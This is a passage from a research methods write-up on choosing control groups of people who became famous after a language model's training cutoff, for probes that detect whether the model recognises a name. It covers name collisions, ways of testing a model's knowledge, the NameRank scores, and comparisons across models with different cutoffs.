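2. **Search Wikidata for the same label or alias.** Aliases are the other names Wikidata records for a person, so they can reveal an older singer whose legal name matches. *When the Text Is Silent* rejected a control name if it belonged to a person with ten or more sitelinks, which are links to pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites. A probe may pick up fainter familiarity, so a limit of two or three seems safer. The search should include places, companies and fictional characters.
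3. **Read the disambiguation page on Wikipedia**, in the last version from before *C*, the latest plausible cutoff. The current version may list the newcomer and other people whom the model could not have read about.
4. **Count the full name in text from before *C***, read a sample of the passages, and sort them by person. Passages about the newcomer are leakage, and the rest are collisions. Sixty passages about one namesake teach a model more facts than one passage each about sixty namesakes, but they may make the name itself equally familiar.
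5. **Ask the model who the person is**, several times and without context, and note whom it describes. If it keeps describing the same older person, and outside records confirm that this person exists, exclude the name.

Without the outside records in the last step, the model's behaviour would determine which names stay in the control group. Dropping the names with the highest probe scores is the same mistake.

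These steps mostly catch full-name collisions. Excluding everyone who shares a surname with a known person would leave almost nobody, so it is better to record the best-known earlier bearer of each surname and flag surnames mostly associated with one person. The researcher can then score flagged and unflagged newcomers with the same fixed probe. If the flagged names score higher, partial recognition is a likely explanation, though relatives of famous people may also have had coverage of their own before the cutoff.

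### What a context phrase adds

A phrase like "the footballer" can make clear which Michael Jackson a question is about. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well five models separate identical names that refer to different things, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. They used a score that reaches 1 when the activations for each person or place form a separate group. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. So with enough context, the model separates most namesakes within the first quarter of its 32 layers.

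A phrase that identifies the person can affect the vector at the name only if it comes before the name. In "Who is the footballer Michael Jackson?", the vector at "Jackson" can reflect the word "footballer". In "Who is Michael Jackson, the footballer?", the word comes after the name, so a probe that reads the name's last token will score him exactly as it scores the singer. Sakata and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model each sentence twice and measuring at the name in the second copy. A probe study could do the same, or measure at the end of the question, as Brzezinka did.

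A phrase that identifies the person also gives the model information about them. A model told that someone is a footballer can guess that he has played for a club and trained since childhood. Li and Shi's descriptions give each person's role, employer and field but leave out works and dates, and their scoring ignores anything a model could have guessed from the description. Invented people with equally detailed descriptions scored 0.02 or less. When the researchers added the name of a person's best-known work to the description, recognition of that person changed by −0.01 on average. Recognition had appeared to rise under an earlier scoring rule, which gave models credit for repeating the work's name.

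With a probe, no judge discounts the information in the prompt. The word "footballer" changes the activations directly and may move them towards those of famous footballers. Context can make one candidate more likely as well as rule others out, as in Shwartz and colleagues' results for "Marco". The phrase could therefore raise the probe's score for an unknown person.

If researchers add a descriptive phrase such as "the footballer", they should give one to every name in both groups, at the same level of detail. If they add it only to names shared with an older figure, the probe could learn that "the footballer" means unknown, since most of those names would be in the unknown group. It also helps to score each name with and without its phrase. If the phrase raises the scores of invented footballers as much as those of real newcomers, the increase doesn't come from knowledge of the newcomers.

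*When the Text Is Silent* tested a sentence warning that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. The warning eliminated the unsupported labels. In a probe study, the warning would have to come before the name to affect the activations at the name. It would also make little sense for the known group, whose members are the public figures.

### The cost of keeping only unusual names

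Strict screening removes people with common names, and the remaining names may be unusual enough for a probe to use their spelling as a surface cue. It also removes people of some nationalities more often than others. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese names are often identical when written in the Latin alphabet, so a list that excluded all shared names would contain few of them, while the known group might still include plenty.

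Besides making strangers look familiar, common names can make known people harder for a model to recognise. Li and Shi cite an earlier finding by Li that models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often as others. Facts about one Wei Zhang are apparently harder to retrieve when the training text mentions many people with that name. If a study labels people as known when the model answers questions about them correctly, its known group will already lean towards distinctive names.

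One remedy is to add detail to the name. When Li and Shi tested the names of the 103 medallists of a Chinese informatics contest, they put the Chinese characters next to the Latin spelling and gave the year and school. A probe study that did this would also have to use both scripts for Chinese names in the known group.

Researchers can also screen the known people by the same rules as the new ones, ignoring the famous person and looking only for others with the same name. This removes some convenient examples, including Michael Jordan, who shares his name with a prominent computer scientist. If it removes too many, researchers can exclude only people who share their exact full name with someone else, and match the two groups on how common their first names and surnames are. Census tables make this matching easy for American names, but a Korean singer or a Peruvian footballer requires figures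 from their own country.

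## Testing whether the model knows the person

A researcher who can't search a model's training text can still ask the model about the people on the list. Even when the text is searchable, a few questions are an easy way to check the mention counts. But a single answer is weak evidence, because a model can fail to state facts it learned in training and can state correct facts that weren't in its training text.

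The questions test the model's weights only if web search is off. A model that looks up Diana Moreno will describe her correctly even if its training text never mentioned her. An open-weight model on the researcher's own computer can't search unless someone has connected it to a search tool, but a commercial chat service may search on its own. Each question should also start a new conversation, because an earlier question can give away the answer to a later one.

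### Failures that don't show ignorance

Developers train chat models to decline some questions instead of guessing, so "I don't know this person" is partly a product of that training. Ferrando and colleagues made a model refuse almost every question by strengthening one direction in its activations, without removing any facts. Of the 36 models Li and Shi questioned, some refused often and others never did, so a count of refusals reflects a model's tendency to refuse as much as its knowledge. Researchers can instead ask for a best guess and rule out "unknown" as an answer. They can also question the base model, the version from before chat training, but then they have to run the probe on the base model too.

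The wording of the question also affects the verdict. Li and Shi asked about 136 people and things in four wordings. The overall share that models recognised stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, but for the same model and name, two wordings led to different verdicts about one time in ten. Most disagreements were over names near the threshold of recognition. One wording isn't enough for choosing a control group, because the choice depends on individual verdicts and the doubtful cases are people near that threshold.

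Some facts never come out at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B. The questions asked for spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which are hard to guess and have one clear answer. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as

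*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a probe. Unlike the probes that recognise names, this probe uses the model's activations for a question paired with a proposed answer to predict whether the answer is right.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2%, and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The list had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of the pairs, and the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

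*K* from the probe was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than *K* from the best output-based score, with the gap ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter rule, which also required that no other phrasing of the correct answer had come up and that its probability was below 1%. The 9% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of hidden facts, because a correct answer can rank first by luck, especially when there are few wrong ones. The results still suggest that a test with only five or ten attempts can miss facts the model knows.

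### Correct answers that are guesses

A model can infer a good deal about a person from their name alone. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 residents of the European Union checked what GPT-4o generated about them. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 personal features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken, though most of these people were presumably unknown to it. A model that has read nothing about a particular Giulia can still infer that this person is probably a woman who speaks Italian.

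Staufer and Morehouse point out that the accuracy held up for traits that are less common worldwide, such as blue eyes. This is weak evidence of memory, because a model could guess such traits from the name. Blue eyes are a sensible guess for a Lars Eriksson, so the right comparison is with people who have similar names.

Writing the questions after the cutoff doesn't prevent guessing either. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which go back to 1984. It answered 67.0% of all the clues correctly, and 65.0% of the 8,950 that aired after its cutoff. The later clues still mostly asked about old things, since the show tests history, science and geography. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95% on clues from after its cutoff. But the researchers divided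 the clues by Qwen's cutoff, and Opus 4.8 is a much newer model that may have trained on text from 2025, so only the Qwen figures are good evidence here.

Questions about a person who became famous after the cutoff should cover facts that were on record before it, such as the person's school, first employer or teenage sports club. If any text about the person leaked into the training data, it would contain facts of this kind. A model released in 2024 will fail questions about the winner of a 2026 election if they cover only her victory and her time in office, even if its training text included a dozen articles about her from 2022. A researcher would learn nothing about leakage from those failures.

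The facts should also be hard to guess from the person's name, nationality and profession. For most people, the name of a spouse or a debut album is a much better choice than country of birth. People who became famous after the cutoff are well documented by now, so a researcher can usually find a handful of suitable facts in later profiles, though finding 20 takes some work.

### Ways of asking

| Test | Success by luck | Main weakness |
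|---|---|---|
| Open question, one answer | Rare if the fact is hard to guess | Misses facts that the model has but doesn't produce |
| Open question, many answers | Rises with every attempt | Can't tell a rare memory from a lucky hit |
| Multiple choice | At least 25% with four options, often much more | Hardly detects a small amount of knowledge |
| Probability of true against false facts | 1% with 99 equally plausible alternatives | Common answers rank high for everybody |
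| Asking whether the model knows the person | No fixed rate | Depends on refusal training and on general fame |

The best starting point is an open question about a fact that is hard to guess, because a correct answer is strong evidence that the model knows the person. Asking the question repeatedly reveals some of the knowledge that a single answer misses. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, the model's most likely answer was right for 21% of the questions, but at least one of 1,000 samples was right for 44%. However, a model that names enough spouses or record labels will eventually name the right one by chance. A fair test therefore compares how often the model gives the correct answer for the person in question with how often it gives the same answer for similar people. If a model names a certain football academy for 4 in 100 young Brazilian players, naming it in 4 of 100 answers about a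 newly famous player is no evidence that it knows that player.

A model can answer a question consistently without knowing the answer. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions about events after March 25, 2025, by which time the largest of the three had already been released. It asked each question 11 times. On a set that excluded questions the models could answer in open-ended form, the models chose the same option 71 to 80% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong.

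The 25% expected from random guessing is also the wrong baseline for multiple-choice questions. On questions about current events, selected by date alone, the three OLMo 2 models scored 48%, 53% and 61%. They couldn't have read about the events, but one option is often more plausible than the others. This makes another result of Ye and colleagues harder to interpret. They asked about things whose names occur exactly once in the training text, and the models scored between 54% and 68%. The researchers compare these scores with 25% and conclude that the models kept a trace of that one mention. But the smallest and largest models scored only about six to eight points higher than they did on events they had never read about, and a difference in the difficulty of the questions could account for that.

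Models that expose their token probabilities allow a finer test. The researcher starts a sentence such as "She went to school in", and compares the probability of the true town with those of many false ones. WikiMem, an earlier tool by Staufer, does this for 243 kinds of personal fact, in several wordings each. The true answer may still win because it is common. Boston is a likely home town for almost any American, so it makes sense to subtract what the model does for other people:

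advantage of *v* = log *P*(*v* | this name) − average of log *P*(*v* | similar names)

*v* is the true answer, and the similar names belong to people of the same background and profession. An advantage near zero means that the name made the true answer no more likely than the similar names did. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so refusals don't interfere. However, the method misses some knowledge that a probe can find, as the Volvo example shows.

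Gekhman and colleagues also showed the models each proposed answer and measured the probability that the models would call it true. This score outperformed every other output-based score in all of their comparisons, so models can often confirm an answer that they are unlikely to produce. It is a useful second test for a control group after the open questions.

Whatever the question format, experimenters should also ask the model the same questions about people it is supposed to know. If it can't name the youth clubs of established stars, its failure to name a newcomer's doesn't show that it doesn't know the newcomer. Judged by its answers to open questions, Brzezinka's smallest model would have seemed not to know even the famous athletes.

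### What 20 questions can establish

Suppose a model answers none of 20 open questions about a person correctly, and that lucky guesses are practically impossible. Let *p* be the rate at which it would answer such questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If the model fails all 20 questions, the 95% upper limit on the share of these facts it can recall is about 14%. A model that could recall one in eight would still fail all 20 about 7% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failed questions, and few people have that many checkable facts on record from before they were famous. These figures also assume that the answers are independent, which is optimistic. A single newspaper profile may be the source for both a newcomer's school and her home town. The model then tends to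 recall both or neither, and the true limit is higher.

The test is more informative about a whole group than about one person. If the model fails every question about each of 250 people, the 95% upper limit on the share of such people about whom it would get at least one answer right is 1.2%. Even if those few scored like famous people on the probe, the loss by the leakage formula would be less than 0.006 on an AUROC of 0.98. For a group, the test can therefore rule out more than a small effect on the AUROC from knowledge that shows in the model's answers, but it can't rule out an effect from a faint familiarity that never shows in them.

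Multiple-choice questions are much worse than open questions at detecting partial knowledge. With 20 four-option questions and equally plausible options, guessing gives 5 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A model that knows two of the facts and guesses the other 18 would average 2 + 18/4 = 6.5. To keep false alarms below 5%, the researcher has to require at least 9 correct answers, which this model would reach only about 14% of the time. On an open test, it would give two correct answers, provided it produced what it knew. Detecting a model that knows a tenth of the facts, with 80% reliability, would take roughly 220 multiple-choice questions.

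Ranking by probability is more sensitive if there are enough false alternatives. With 9 for each fact, the true answer comes first by luck 10% of the time, or on average twice in 20 questions, so knowledge of two facts is again hard to distinguish from luck. With 99, the true answer comes first by luck an average of 0.2 times in 20 questions, and the chance of this happening two or more times is only 1.7%. The extra alternatives require only more computing time. This calculation assumes that all 100 answers are equally plausible beforehand, so the answers should be ranked by how much more probable each is for this person than for similar names, instead of by raw probability.

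### The NameRank instrument

The most carefully specified open-question test for people is probably NameRank, which Li and Shi published in July 2026 and used for their results on laureates and medallists. Its one fixed question asks what the model knows about the person, in about 150 words, and invites it to answer "unknown" if it doesn't recognise the name. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then judges each answer against a reference text about the person. The score is

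NameRank = (number of models that recognise the person) / 36

The judge checks the answer for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the question. It may use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but it may accept one only if it can confirm it, because invented biographies often sound right. Li and Shi tried a simpler measure, the similarity between an answer and the reference text. It averaged 0.88 for recognised people and things and 0.80 for confident answers that showed no recognition, but the two ranges overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

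The floor, the score that invented people get, was 0.02 or less. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the contents. The floor for people is low, but it rests on only 41 invented people and things, of which only six were ordinary researchers. The errors also came mostly from the smaller open-weight models, which probe studies tend to use. A researcher who borrows the method should measure the floor again on the model under test.

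The verdicts also depend on the judge. Two other models judged a sample of 538 answers again. Claude Opus 4.6 credited 58% of them, close to Gemini's 57%, but GPT-5.1 credited only 42%. All three put the groups in much the same order, which is what matters for NameRank's own purpose. For little-known researchers, though, the rates were 42% with Gemini, 40% with Claude and 18% with GPT-5.1, so the choice of judge can change whether such a person counts as known.

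For post-cutoff people, it seems best for the judge to credit only facts on a list that the researcher has checked, with a date for each. A judge with a recent cutoff may have been trained on text about the newcomer's later career and could credit a vague answer that happens to fit. Li and Shi averaged over 36 models and collected a single answer per model, but the researcher needs a verdict on one model, so each question should be asked several times. Their acknowledgements state that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which is another reason to replicate the results independently.

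### Asking the model whether it knows the person

The cheapest test is to ask "Do you know who this is?" and believe the answer. Li and Shi tried a version of it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model saw 3,350 pairs of names and said which of the two it knew more about, with "equal" and "neither" as further options. From the choices, the researchers gave each name *i* a strength *s*ᵢ, fitted so that

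*P*(*i* preferred to *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

with an extra term for ties. The resulting rankings mostly followed general fame. They correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with the share of all 36 models that knew each name. Their correlation with how well the model itself had described the names it knew was about zero (−0.09 to 0.04). The three rankings agreed with each other at 0.90 or more, although they came from different companies' models.

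There is good evidence that self-reports follow fame, but it is less certain that they contain nothing about the model's own knowledge, because that knowledge was measured poorly. Li and Shi scored each description by how much of a reference text it covered. Some reference texts are harder to cover than others, and Li and Shi warn against using the scores to compare depth of knowledge between names. When the model knew only one name of a pair, it picked the known name in 63 to 74% of cases and the unknown one in 9 to 14%, and mostly said "neither" in the rest. In the few pairs where the unknown name was more famous, the models rarely claimed to know it and mostly became more reluctant to choose either name. In 684 pairs of an invented name and a known one, a model preferred the invented name only once.

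So in these three models, a claim to know someone was much more informative than a denial. Fame is also less of a confound for post-cutoff people than for others, since a model could have absorbed only the fame they had before the cutoff. But the experiment compared names in pairs, and all three models were large commercial ones, so Llama 3.1 8B might not answer a plain yes-or-no question as reliably.

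Ye and colleagues' results show how tests of small models can mislead. They asked the OLMo 2 models whether proposed answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged 66% of the answers about recent events, but only 28% of the answers about academic facts from its own training text. The researchers describe this as overconfidence, but the scores fit a model that calls nearly every answer wrong. Its answers were wrong 67% of the time on recent events and 24% of the time on academic facts, so rejecting every answer would have produced almost the same scores and made the model seem to judge better where it knew less. Similarly, a model that always denies knowing a person would score well on a list of people it doesn't know.

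### Two ways to define unseen questions

If some questions about new events are answerable, it is tempting to delete the ones that the model gets right. Ye and colleagues did this and also reported the results without the deletion, which makes their paper unusually useful here. One set contains questions about events after March 25, 2025, selected by date alone. For the other, they turned each question into an open one and asked three OLMo 2 models to answer it 11 times each. If any of the 33 answers was correct, they dropped the question. These are the multiple-choice scores on both sets, in percent:

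| Model | Current events, date alone | Current events, filtered | RealTime QA, date alone | RealTime QA, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.5 | 32.9 | 24.6 | 33.9 |
| 13B | 52.6 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| 32B | 60.5 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 43.6 |

(RealTime QA is an existing collection of quiz questions about the news.)

Both definitions have a flaw, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Selecting by date lets in questions that a model can answer from older knowledge. Filtering by failure selects on the outcome, so a low score on the remaining questions is partly a result of the selection. On current events, the filter lowered accuracy by about 15 to 17 points. On RealTime QA, scores rose instead, which is surprising because the filter removes questions the models got right. Perhaps the questions that are hardest in open form have easier sets of options. Even on the filtered questions, the models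 scored above 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so they could still recognize some answers after failing the questions 33 times in open form.

The definition of unseen material changes the conclusions, including those about the models' internal state. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to recognise correct answers and reported the average probability it gave to them. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this was 78% for facts from web pages in the training text. It was 83% for current events selected by date alone and 51% for those that remained after the filter. The internal signal therefore appears to collapse on unseen material only when the filter is used to define it.

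The model's ability to judge its own answers shows the same dependence, though less strongly. According to the abstract, it falls to 49% on unseen content, which matches the largest model's results when it reasons step by step on the filtered questions. Without that reasoning it was 53 to 55%, and on questions selected by date alone it was 64 to 67%, compared with 80 to 84% on content from the training text.

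A researcher can keep everyone who became famous after the cutoff, or only those the model fails to describe. Filtering out the people the model can describe removes some who had real coverage before the cutoff, as intended. It also removes people about whom the model merely guessed well, and it favours names that make the model refuse. If the probe responds partly to whatever causes refusals, the filter will raise the probe's score for that reason alone.

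A reasonable policy is to define the main group by dates and early coverage, without looking at the model's answers, and to publish its result alongside the result for the group filtered by those answers. If the AUROC is 0.93 for everyone and 0.94 after the filter, the choice hardly matters. A rise from 0.80 to 0.94 would need an explanation, which could be either leakage or selection. Correct answers about hard facts are still a good reason to recount a person's early coverage.

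### Why the probe can't choose its own control group

Dropping the unknown names with the highest probe scores can inflate the AUROC. Suppose a probe detects nothing, so that known and unknown names get scores from the same distribution and the AUROC is 0.5. If the top fifth of the unknown names are removed as "probably known", the rest occupy the lower 80% of that distribution, with an average percentile of 40. A random known name then scores higher than a random remaining unknown name 60% of the time, so the AUROC rises to 0.6 even though the probe hasn't changed. Removing the top half raises it to 0.75.

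A second probe from another layer will tend to share the first probe's mistakes about surnames and rare spellings, because both read activations that the model computed from the same name. A sparse autoencoder's recognition latent has the same weakness.

Questions are more independent of the probe, but they can't settle whether the model knows a person either. Suppose the probe gives a newcomer a high score, but the model answers no questions about her correctly. Either the probe is wrong, or the model has knowledge that it doesn't express, as Gekhman and colleagues found for some facts. Comparing the score with the answers can't show which. Only evidence from outside the model can help, such as mention counts in an open corpus, news archives, and the dates when the person became famous. Having such evidence is the main practical advantage of using post-cutoff people rather than a list of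 names that the model merely fails to recognise.

The search for outside evidence should cover every newcomer, or at least a random sample from the whole range of scores, and someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide which coverage counts. A researcher who looks up the early coverage of only the ten highest-scoring newcomers will probably find something for several of them, since most people who become famous have left some trace. The same search might find just as much for the ten lowest.

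## The same names in models with earlier and later cutoffs

Two groups of names can always differ in some unnoticed way, such as spelling, age or nationality. When people became famous after one model's cutoff but before another's, researchers can test the same names in both models. For example, Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor can appear in the training data of a model trained on text from 2026, but not in that of a model from 2024. If a probe groups his name with the unknown names in the earlier model and with the known names in the later one, the spelling of his name can't explain the change.

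This comparison needs names that are rare or absent in the earlier model's training text but common in the later model's. Names of people who became famous between the two cutoffs meet this requirement, whereas invented names and those of most obscure people remain rare or absent in later text.

### The difference-in-differences formula

A later model usually differs from an earlier one in more than its cutoff. If it is larger or better trained, it will recognise more people of every kind. Economists deal with changes of this sort by subtracting the change in a comparison group, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

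effect = (*N*₂ − *N*₁) − (*K*₂ − *K*₁)

*N* is the recognition of the new people, *K* is the recognition of people who were famous all along, and 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later models. If recognition rises from 0.05 to 0.75 for the new people and from 0.80 to 0.90 for the others, the effect is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

The formula assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the later model had been trained on no text about the new people. This assumption often fails near the ends of the scale. A group at 0.98 cannot gain 0.10, and a group near zero may gain almost nothing from a better model because there is little text about its members.

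### NameRank's cutoff experiment

Li and Shi ran a version of this experiment on their panel of 36 models, whose cutoffs run from October 2023 to March 2026, to test whether models fail to recognise some people only because the text about them is too recent. They chose two groups whose names were published in a known month. These were the people listed as authors on the DeepSeek-V3 technical report (December 2024) and on the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety documentation for that model (August 2025). For each group, they compared models with cutoffs before that month to models with later cutoffs. They used established groups, such as computer science professors, as controls. The figures are average recognition rates on the NameRank test.

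| Listed authors | Earlier cutoffs | Later cutoffs | Change | Change in controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.01 | 0.12 | +0.11 | +0.35 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5 system card | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.17 |

Both differences are negative, so the listed authors gained less than people whom models could have read about all along. Li and Shi sum this up as "Recognition is not ingestion". A model can't recognise people it has never read about, but it may also fail to recognise people whose names were in its training text.

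Recognition of long-established groups also rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for each year later the training cutoff was. Li and Shi attribute this to newer models being more capable and more likely to give a definite answer, and warn against comparing raw scores between models of different ages.

Models that could have been trained on the two documents still recognised only 12% and 4% of the authors, which supports the conclusion without any subtraction. The negative differences are much weaker evidence, because they depend on the choice of controls. Recognition of professors and working researchers rose by 0.30 and 0.24 a year, but recognition of gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, who were about as obscure as the listed authors, rose by only 0.07. At the controls' usual pace, a gain of 0.35 corresponds to a cutoff 1.2 to 1.5 years later, over which the medallists would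 have gained about 0.1. If the medallists were the control group, the difference for the DeepSeek authors would be close to zero instead of −0.24.

The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in probabilities or odds. The odds of recognising a DeepSeek author rose from about 1 to 99 to 12 to 88, a factor of 13. If the controls had gone from 0.35 to 0.70, their odds would have risen by a factor of 4, so the DeepSeek authors would have gained more on the odds scale. For the GPT-5 figures, an average over all 36 models should lie between 0.04 and 0.05, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.09 for the same group. The two results may come from different scoring runs.

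Listed authors are also poor substitutes for people who became famous. Most of them appear as one name in a long list, with no biography, and few newspapers wrote about them. A new mayor or pope is the subject of thousands of articles that repeat the name alongside the same facts. The experiment shows that a mention in a well-known document does little to help models recognise a name, but it doesn't show how quickly models come to recognise someone who receives wide coverage.

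### How much attention and time recognition takes

Li and Shi's study of news events is closer to that question. They took 258 events from 2021 to 2023, such as elections, storms and trials, and measured attention by the page views of each event's English Wikipedia article in its first year. Recognition rose from 0.61 in the least-viewed tenth, where the typical article had about 2,400 views, to 0.95 in the most-viewed tenth, where it had about 3.3 million. The height of the peak mattered more than how long attention lasted, with an increase of one standard deviation raising recognition by 0.13 for the (logarithmic) peak and 0.04 for duration. If recognition of people follows the same pattern, the best candidates for a two-model experiment are those who became famous in a large burst of coverage.

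Events from 2023 scored 0.13 lower than events from 2021 that received equal attention. Li and Shi suggest that text about the newer events was still accumulating and that some models' cutoffs fell in 2023. But only three of the 36 models had cutoffs that year, all between October and December. Even if those three had missed every 2023 event, the score would have fallen by at most 3/36, or 0.08. Accumulating text therefore probably explains part of the gap, so a later model should have at least a year of text from after each person became famous.

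New words allow a similar comparison, because they also have a date before which almost nobody wrote about them. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 new Korean words by their earliest known use and asked 21 models to define about 2,500 of them without context. The five models in the paper's main analysis over time could define only 13 to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. Among the 12 models with documented cutoffs, the range was wider, from 0.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the Korean model Solar Pro 4 defined 1.1%. Some words from a cutoff year first appeared after the cutoff month, so these percentages include words that the model couldn't have read.

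Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points for each year between a word's first use and the cutoff, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for how often the word occurred in their own collection of texts. That collection isn't the models' training text, so part of the effect of a word's age may come from mentions missing from the collection.

The paper's figures also allow a difference-in-differences calculation, which the paper doesn't make. GPT-5's training cutoff is September 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is February 2026. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, and the same language model graded both.

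| Year of first use | Words | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 558 | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| 2025 | 183 | 23% | 42% | +19 |
| 2026 | 153 | 24% | 26% | +2 |

The later model's advantage is 19 points on words from 2025, which only it could have read, and 4 points on words from 2020. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 26 if all the answers are treated as independent. For words from 2026, most of which were too new for either model, the difference is −2. A two-model experiment on names should produce the same pattern if its probe responds to knowledge.

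GPT-5 could define almost a quarter of the Korean words coined after its cutoff, because the meanings of many can be guessed from the words themselves. Commercial models defined 19.5% of the post-cutoff words that were easiest to guess, but 1.9% of the hardest. A person's name reveals much less about their biography, so the baseline score for people should be lower.

The choice of models also matters. Solar Pro 4 has the same cutoff as GPT-5.6 Sol but defined only 15% of the words from 2025. GPT-5 defined more of them, even though its training text ended before those words appeared. A researcher who compared GPT-5 with Solar Pro 4 would therefore find lower recognition of the new words in the model with the later cutoff.

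### Differences in size, tokenizer and refusal training

If the later model is also larger, some of the newcomers' gain comes from its size. Household names can't be used to measure how much, because a probe already scores them near the top in both models. A better control group is people who had about as much coverage before the earlier cutoff as the newcomers had by the later one. Their scores can still rise with a better model, so the change in their scores is a fair estimate of how much to subtract from the newcomers' gain.

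A new tokenizer can also undo the main advantage of the design, because it can split the same name into different tokens, as happened between the smaller and larger Bielik models. Researchers should count the tokens of every name in both models and prefer a pair of models with the same tokenizer.

Refusal training mainly affects answers to questions, and using base models avoids most of this problem. In chat models, refusal training may also change the activations used by a probe, especially at the end of the question.

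The cutoffs must also be far enough apart. The safe date is the latest plausible cutoff for the earlier model, as in the inclusion rule, and the earliest plausible cutoff for the later model, because the later model's training data must cover the newcomers. Pęzik and colleagues list August 2024 as the stated cutoff for two versions of Google's Gemma 3, but the accuracy of the smaller one, with 4 billion parameters, dropped on questions about news from January 2024. A researcher who used the stated date for that model could overestimate how well it covers seven months of news.

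With a margin of *m* before the newcomers' fame and *g* after it, the period from which researchers can choose people is

length = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) − *m* − *g*

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two safe dates. The open OLMo models show how short this can be. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives a cutoff of February or March 2023 for OLMo-7B, and OLMo 3's training text runs to the end of 2024. With six months before and a year after, only people who became famous between about September and December 2023 qualify. OLMo 2, with a cutoff of December 2023, is too close to OLMo-7B for any. Effective cutoffs based on perplexity are no help in choosing a pair. In the same paper, they put OLMo-7B at early 2020 and the newer OLMo 2 7B at September 2018, which reverses their order.

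### Models trained up to successive dates

Finance researchers have already built model families that suit this design. They want to test whether a model can predict share prices from news, and a model that has read about later events would have an unfair advantage.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the same architecture and about 100 billion tokens of training text. The researchers trained every model from scratch and released the weights. They selected web pages by the date on which Common Crawl copied them, so a page can be much older than its date but not newer. The chat versions' average scores on general benchmarks range only from 39.4 to 41.8, so differences in overall ability should be small. The trend in perplexity on dated text reverses at each model's cutoff, which suggests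 that the dates are right. (As *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, points out, a rise in perplexity after a cutoff needs comparison with a control model.)

The DatedGPT models probably store little factual knowledge, however. They score about 23 to 24% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, no better than guessing. They may still be good enough for a probe, since Brzezinka's smallest model was good enough and is a similar size. Their training text comes from educational web pages, so scientists' and politicians' names are likely to work better than footballers'. Yan and colleagues also tested PIT, a similar series with 4 billion parameters, which may store more about individual people.

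ChronoGPT is a family of language models with yearly training cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. According to *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), each model continues training from the previous year's, so researchers can compare the same network before and after it trains on another year of text. A probe can't be transferred between two models trained separately from scratch, because their activations are unrelated. A single probe might work on ChronoGPT models from neighbouring years, but a researcher would have to check this on people who were famous in all of those years.

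He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, added chat training to ChronoGPT. They kept only example conversations that required no knowledge from after 1999 and used the same set for every yearly model, so refusal training should differ little between years. DatedGPT's chat versions use different examples for each year, so its base models are the better choice for a probe.

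He and colleagues then gave the models a list of three successive American presidents and had them complete the next name. No model gave the right name for an election after its cutoff. The 2010 model was the first to name Barack Obama, who won in November 2008, even though the 2009 model's text ran to the end of 2009. Joe Biden appeared in the 2021 model, about a year after his election. Models from 2015 onwards repeated George W. Bush instead of naming Obama. The test requires one particular fact, so some of these models may have recognised Obama's name without completing the list correctly. The results still suggest a delay of a year or more for small models, and perhaps some forgetting as training on newer text continued. Experiments therefore need people who were famous all along as controls for both forgetting and improvement.

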